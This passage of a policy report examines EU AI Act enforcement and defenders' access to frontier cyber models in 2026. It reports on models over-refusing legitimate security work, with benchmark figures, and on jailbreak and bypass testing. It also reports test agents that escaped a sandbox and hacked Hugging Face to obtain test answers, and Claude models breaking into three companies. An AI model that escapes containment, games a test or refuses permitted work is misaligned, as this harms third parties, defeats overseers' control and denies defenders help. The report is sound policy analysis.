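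Critics also argue that restrictions constrain only honest users, because attackers can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. CEPS cites the Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular ranking. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. If so, a defender who cannot get help from Fable 5 may be worse equipped than the attacker.

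Anthropic replies that even a short head start is worth having. In June it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted the most important software patched by then. CEPS accepts that a head start could help defenders, provided that more than the largest firms get it. Rankings of general ability are also a poor measure of hacking skill, so the 3.3% gap does not show that attackers already have an equivalent of Mythos.

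How much defenders gain from the head start depends on how fast they can patch. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. This weakens the case for giving everyone the model that is best at finding flaws at once, because maintainers who cannot keep up with today's reports would only receive more. But it strengthens the case for giving those maintainers a model that writes patches, which is how many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview.

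The safeguards seem to stop ordinary misuse. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in an internal test where the classifiers blocked requests outright, though nobody in that test tried to evade the safeguards. An outside tester sent the model single harmful requests and found that it complied with none, with or without 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. Attackers who work patiently over many steps are harder to stop. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general bypass in a brief trial.

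### How often do models refuse honest security work?

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 hands over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) noted, this counts justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower. The rate for defenders could be much higher, however, because most people who use Fable 5 are not doing security work. If one session in 25 involved security work, Anthropic could divert all of those sessions and still report a figure below 5%.

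The figure also dates from the launch. To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no number. The US order therefore left defenders with a stricter filter even after the controls ended.

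A public dashboard provides better figures. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 19 existing benchmarks under the code's four specified risks and used them to grade 18 models. They reworded each test question in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace. The dashboard's worst-case view counts only a model's lowest score on each question.

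A model's cyber offence grade is the average of three tests. One measures whether it complies with requests for cybercrime and fraud, and another whether it helps with known attack techniques. The third, CySecBench, requests offensive capabilities, and graders rate the answers on a scale from flat refusal to a complete answer with working code, which gets the worst mark. Helping can therefore only lower a model's grade, whoever is asking. An exploit that GPT-5.5 writes for a verified defender checking a patch would count as a failure.

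Emmerson and colleagues saw the problem and ran a separate test of legitimate security questions, in which refusing counts as a failure. They show the result on the dashboard but leave it out of the grade. Both columns below give worst-case scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Provider | Cyber offence grade | Answers to legitimate security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.3 | 54.6 |
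| xAI | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenAI | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Z.ai | 61.1 | 75.8 |
| Google | 52.3 | 76.3 |
| Alibaba | 47.8 | 85.0 |
| Meta | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek | 23.5 | 90.6 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 98.8 |

The providers that score best on cyber offence mostly score worst on legitimate questions. xAI is the exception, as its models score almost as well as Anthropic's on cyber offence but far better on legitimate questions, so some refusals of such questions may be avoidable. If the fourth test counted equally towards the grade, xAI would overtake Anthropic, with 72.6 against 68.6.

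Anthropic's 54.6 is a worst-case score, in which a single refusal among several versions of a question is enough to count against a model, so it does not mean that Anthropic's models refuse 45% of honest security questions in daily use. The 18 models do not include Fable 5, Mythos 5 or Astra, and Anthropic's two entries are the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between providers is more informative than any single score.

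The researchers reasonably left out the fourth test because wrongful refusals are not part of the risk they were measuring. The code does not require providers to count such refusals either. But a provider could improve its grade by refusing more requests, and the grade would not reflect the loss to defenders. In 2024, Hugging Face had asked the code's drafters for paired measurements of this kind.

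### What causes each obstacle

Most of these complaints concern decisions by companies or by the US government.

| Obstacle for defenders | Immediate cause | Connection with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 passes security requests to a weaker model | Anthropic's classifiers and its wide safety margin | The code requires appropriate mitigations but leaves the choice to the provider |
| More false alarms since July 2026 | A classifier Anthropic added in response to the US order | No direct one |
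| GPT-5.5 refuses to write exploits for unverified users | OpenAI's safeguards | As for Fable 5 |
| Only about 200 organisations had Mythos by June 2026 | Anthropic's selection, in consultation with the US government | The code lists staged access as a possible mitigation |
| No Fable 5 in Europe from 12 June to 1 July | The US order | None |
| ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | Anthropic's late offer, negotiations over terms and the US order | No direct one |

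Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described security firms' frustration with the June shutdown. That month, more than 100 American and allied experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift its restrictions. CEPS, by contrast, wants more EU oversight. It thinks the existing legal text is mostly sufficient and would like the AI Office to test offensive capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

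The code may still influence the companies' decisions. In announcing Project Glasswing and Fable 5, Anthropic justified the restrictions by the danger of misuse and did not mention the code, but a company that had the code in mind might well give the same reason. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had publicly outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. This shows that OpenAI wants regulators to judge its practice by the code, but not that it would refuse fewer requests without it.

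### What the Commission offers defenders

The European Commission also blames the companies and foreign governments. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, accepts that restricting access may be justified on safety grounds. But it complains that providers often do not explain which organisations qualify or how they choose them, and that these decisions are often made outside Europe. This may keep authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from using the models in time.

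The main remedy is a "European Blueprint" for access, due in the last quarter of 2026. It is to set out criteria for different kinds of applicant, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and a simpler procedure for granting them access. It should also contain plans in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model, as happened in June. The Commission presents the Blueprint as a complement to the code and cites staged access, one of the code's example mitigations. In its view, then, a provider can comply with the code and still give defenders more access.

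But the Blueprint will be guidance and put no new obligations on providers. Anthropic could still refuse a European hospital access to its models despite the criteria. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to American models. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing, which might give European buyers more leverage than they have separately.

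Some of the help does not require American companies' consent. The Commission urges organisations to start using AI tools they can already get, including open-source models, to find flaws and detect attacks. ENISA is to launch a pilot campaign in late 2026 to match maintainers of critical open-source software with sponsors who can provide staff, models or tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix flaws, because finding them has become much faster than fixing them.

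ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also due to build a secure platform by the end of 2026, where authorities and infrastructure operators can test models on simulated systems. Participants will have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The platform would therefore not give a hospital access to Mythos, though the hospital could use it to test models it already has access to.

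## AI hacking incidents and the first enforcement, July to December 2026

In July 2026 two of the code's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computers. On 2 August, three days after the second disclosure, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act. By October the office was questioning both companies about the break-ins.

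### What happened in the tests

On 16 July Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that had commented on the code's drafts, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out the whole attack by itself. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, and had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents got out and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

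Anthropic then announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in Foo's Reuters article, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both had also agreed to send more information, and the officials left open whether a formal follow-up was needed. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents.

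These cases fit the code's entry on loss of control better than its entry on cyber offence, which mainly concerns the help a model gives malicious actors. No such actor was involved at Hugging Face. The European Commission seems to take the same view, since it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control". But the damage came from skills that the cyber offence entry covers, and a provider can hardly assess one risk without the other.

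OpenAI failed to contain the test. Switching off the classifiers was not in itself a lapse, since the code calls for tests with the fewest safety mitigations where appropriate.

### The duty to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces. Commitment 9 of the code turns this phrase into deadlines, which run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

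| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the basic facts, such as the dates, the victims, the model and the chain of events. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It sends a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of the resolution.

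The five-day deadline applies to the Hugging Face case because the code explicitly counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and a model-sharing platform is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. If OpenAI learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, a report made before OpenAI's own announcement on 21 July would have been on time. If it had known earlier, such a report may have been late. In July, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know, among other things, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. If OpenAI had resolved the incident on 21 July, the final report would have been due by 19 September.

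Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, which advises the regulator.

The definitions may leave a gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds cybersecurity breaches to that list. Suppose a model breaks into a company's server, copies a file of test answers and does nothing else. A signatory has five days to report this, but a provider that has not signed, such as Meta, could argue that the law doesn't require a report. That argument would be weaker if the file contained personal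 data, because the theft might then breach fundamental rights.

American state laws require less reporting. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets all of these conditions. OpenAI may therefore have had to report its models' attack to the EU but not to California.

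A company may hesitate to report a breach to the office that can fine it. To reduce this fear, the Commission stated alongside its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. The AI Office can still ask further questions about the report.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The reporting duty, like the rest of Article 55, applies only if the Act does. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have answered that testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

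They have good support in the text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside.

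The Commission's side reads the law more broadly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also said that existing law can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). A recital of the Act supports this broader reading by calling on providers to take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". The code uses similar language, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles exclude.

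The lawyers seem to have the better argument about the unreleased model. However, Arnold and Llerena describe only that model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for models that have not reached the market does not obviously protect it. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the version it was testing, which had no classifiers. That reply is weak under the code, because the risk assessment of a model on the market includes its versions with few or no mitigations.

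The exemption may also only postpone the issue. If a provider later sells a model it once lost control of, it must assess the risk of loss of control before the launch. An assessment that left out the model's break-in would be hard to justify.

Models released only to selected users are more likely to be covered. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a provider that gives a restricted model to three European banks has probably placed it on the market. Supplying the model only to American companies for use in the United States probably would not count. ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 is a harder case, because lending a model to a public agency may not be a commercial activity.

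This leaves a gap where the danger may be greatest, because a company can run its most capable model internally, with the fewest restrictions, for months before the Act clearly applies. Arnold and Llerena criticise American law for the same gap and want it to give governments more insight into unreleased models.

### The new powers and their first use

The AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, a lawyer points out in The Next Web's *The EU can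 now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office has fairly few people to do all this. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still noted criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

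The Office first used its powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that the Office had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. The Office asked how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Borak counted more than 30 companies that received requests, but this number is a poor guide to cyber risk, since Euractiv also gives a figure of more than 30, for questions about copyright.

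The inquiry into the break-ins became public in October. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. In November the Commission asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

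The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although news reports have called this an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and might open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

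Formal proceedings would follow an implementing regulation in force since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists the procedures the regulation covers, including how the Commission opens and closes a case, how a company sees the file and answers preliminary findings in writing, and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model. To impose a fine, the Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

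The companies may also have a defence based on the dates. Their duties had applied since August 2025, but the break-ins took place before the Office could punish anyone. The Office could probably justify a fine more easily for a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as a risk assessment that a company never corrected.

Some groups want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of both the Act and the code, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results, among other things. Stricter enforcement could provoke American retaliation. President Trump threatened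 "substantial" tariffs in July after the EU fined Google under a different law, according to The Next Web.

### What enforcement means for defenders

The incidents are a poor argument for making public models refuse more requests. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the classifiers were off and no customer had asked for anything, so a stricter filter on the public version would have made no difference. Better sandboxes and closer supervision of tests would address the problem directly, without restricting how defenders use the models.

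The Commission's questions, as Virkkunen and the spokesperson described them, covered theft, outside evaluation, monitoring and the companies' response to the incidents, rather than how readily a model answers security questions. Evaluators could benefit from the attention to their access. The questions about monitoring are less welcome to penetration testers, because a company that has to show how it watches for misuse has a reason to keep more of its users' data. Anthropic already required applicants to its vetting programme to accept data retention before the Office sent its first request.

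Access to the strongest cyber models has widened since enforcement began. Anthropic opened vetted access to small firms while the Commission was pursuing its inquiry. There is little reason to credit the AI Office with this, since Anthropic had been extending access since June, but Anthropic did continue despite the prospect of a fine. The clearest tightening of the summer was the stricter classifier on Fable 5, which came in response to the US order and before the Office had any powers.

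Enforcement could still make providers more cautious over time. They now risk a fine if they underestimate what attackers can do with a model, but face no comparable penalty if they turn away a legitimate security researcher. An update to the code could correct this imbalance. The drafters suggested updating it every two years, which would put the first update in mid-2027.

Until then, defenders have few grounds for challenging a refusal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a channel for companies that build products on a general-purpose model to report infringements by its provider. A security firm whose scanner runs on Fable 5 could use this channel if Anthropic broke the law. But excessive refusals don't break any specific rule in the code, so the firm would have to argue that the filter causing them was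 not an "appropriate" mitigation.
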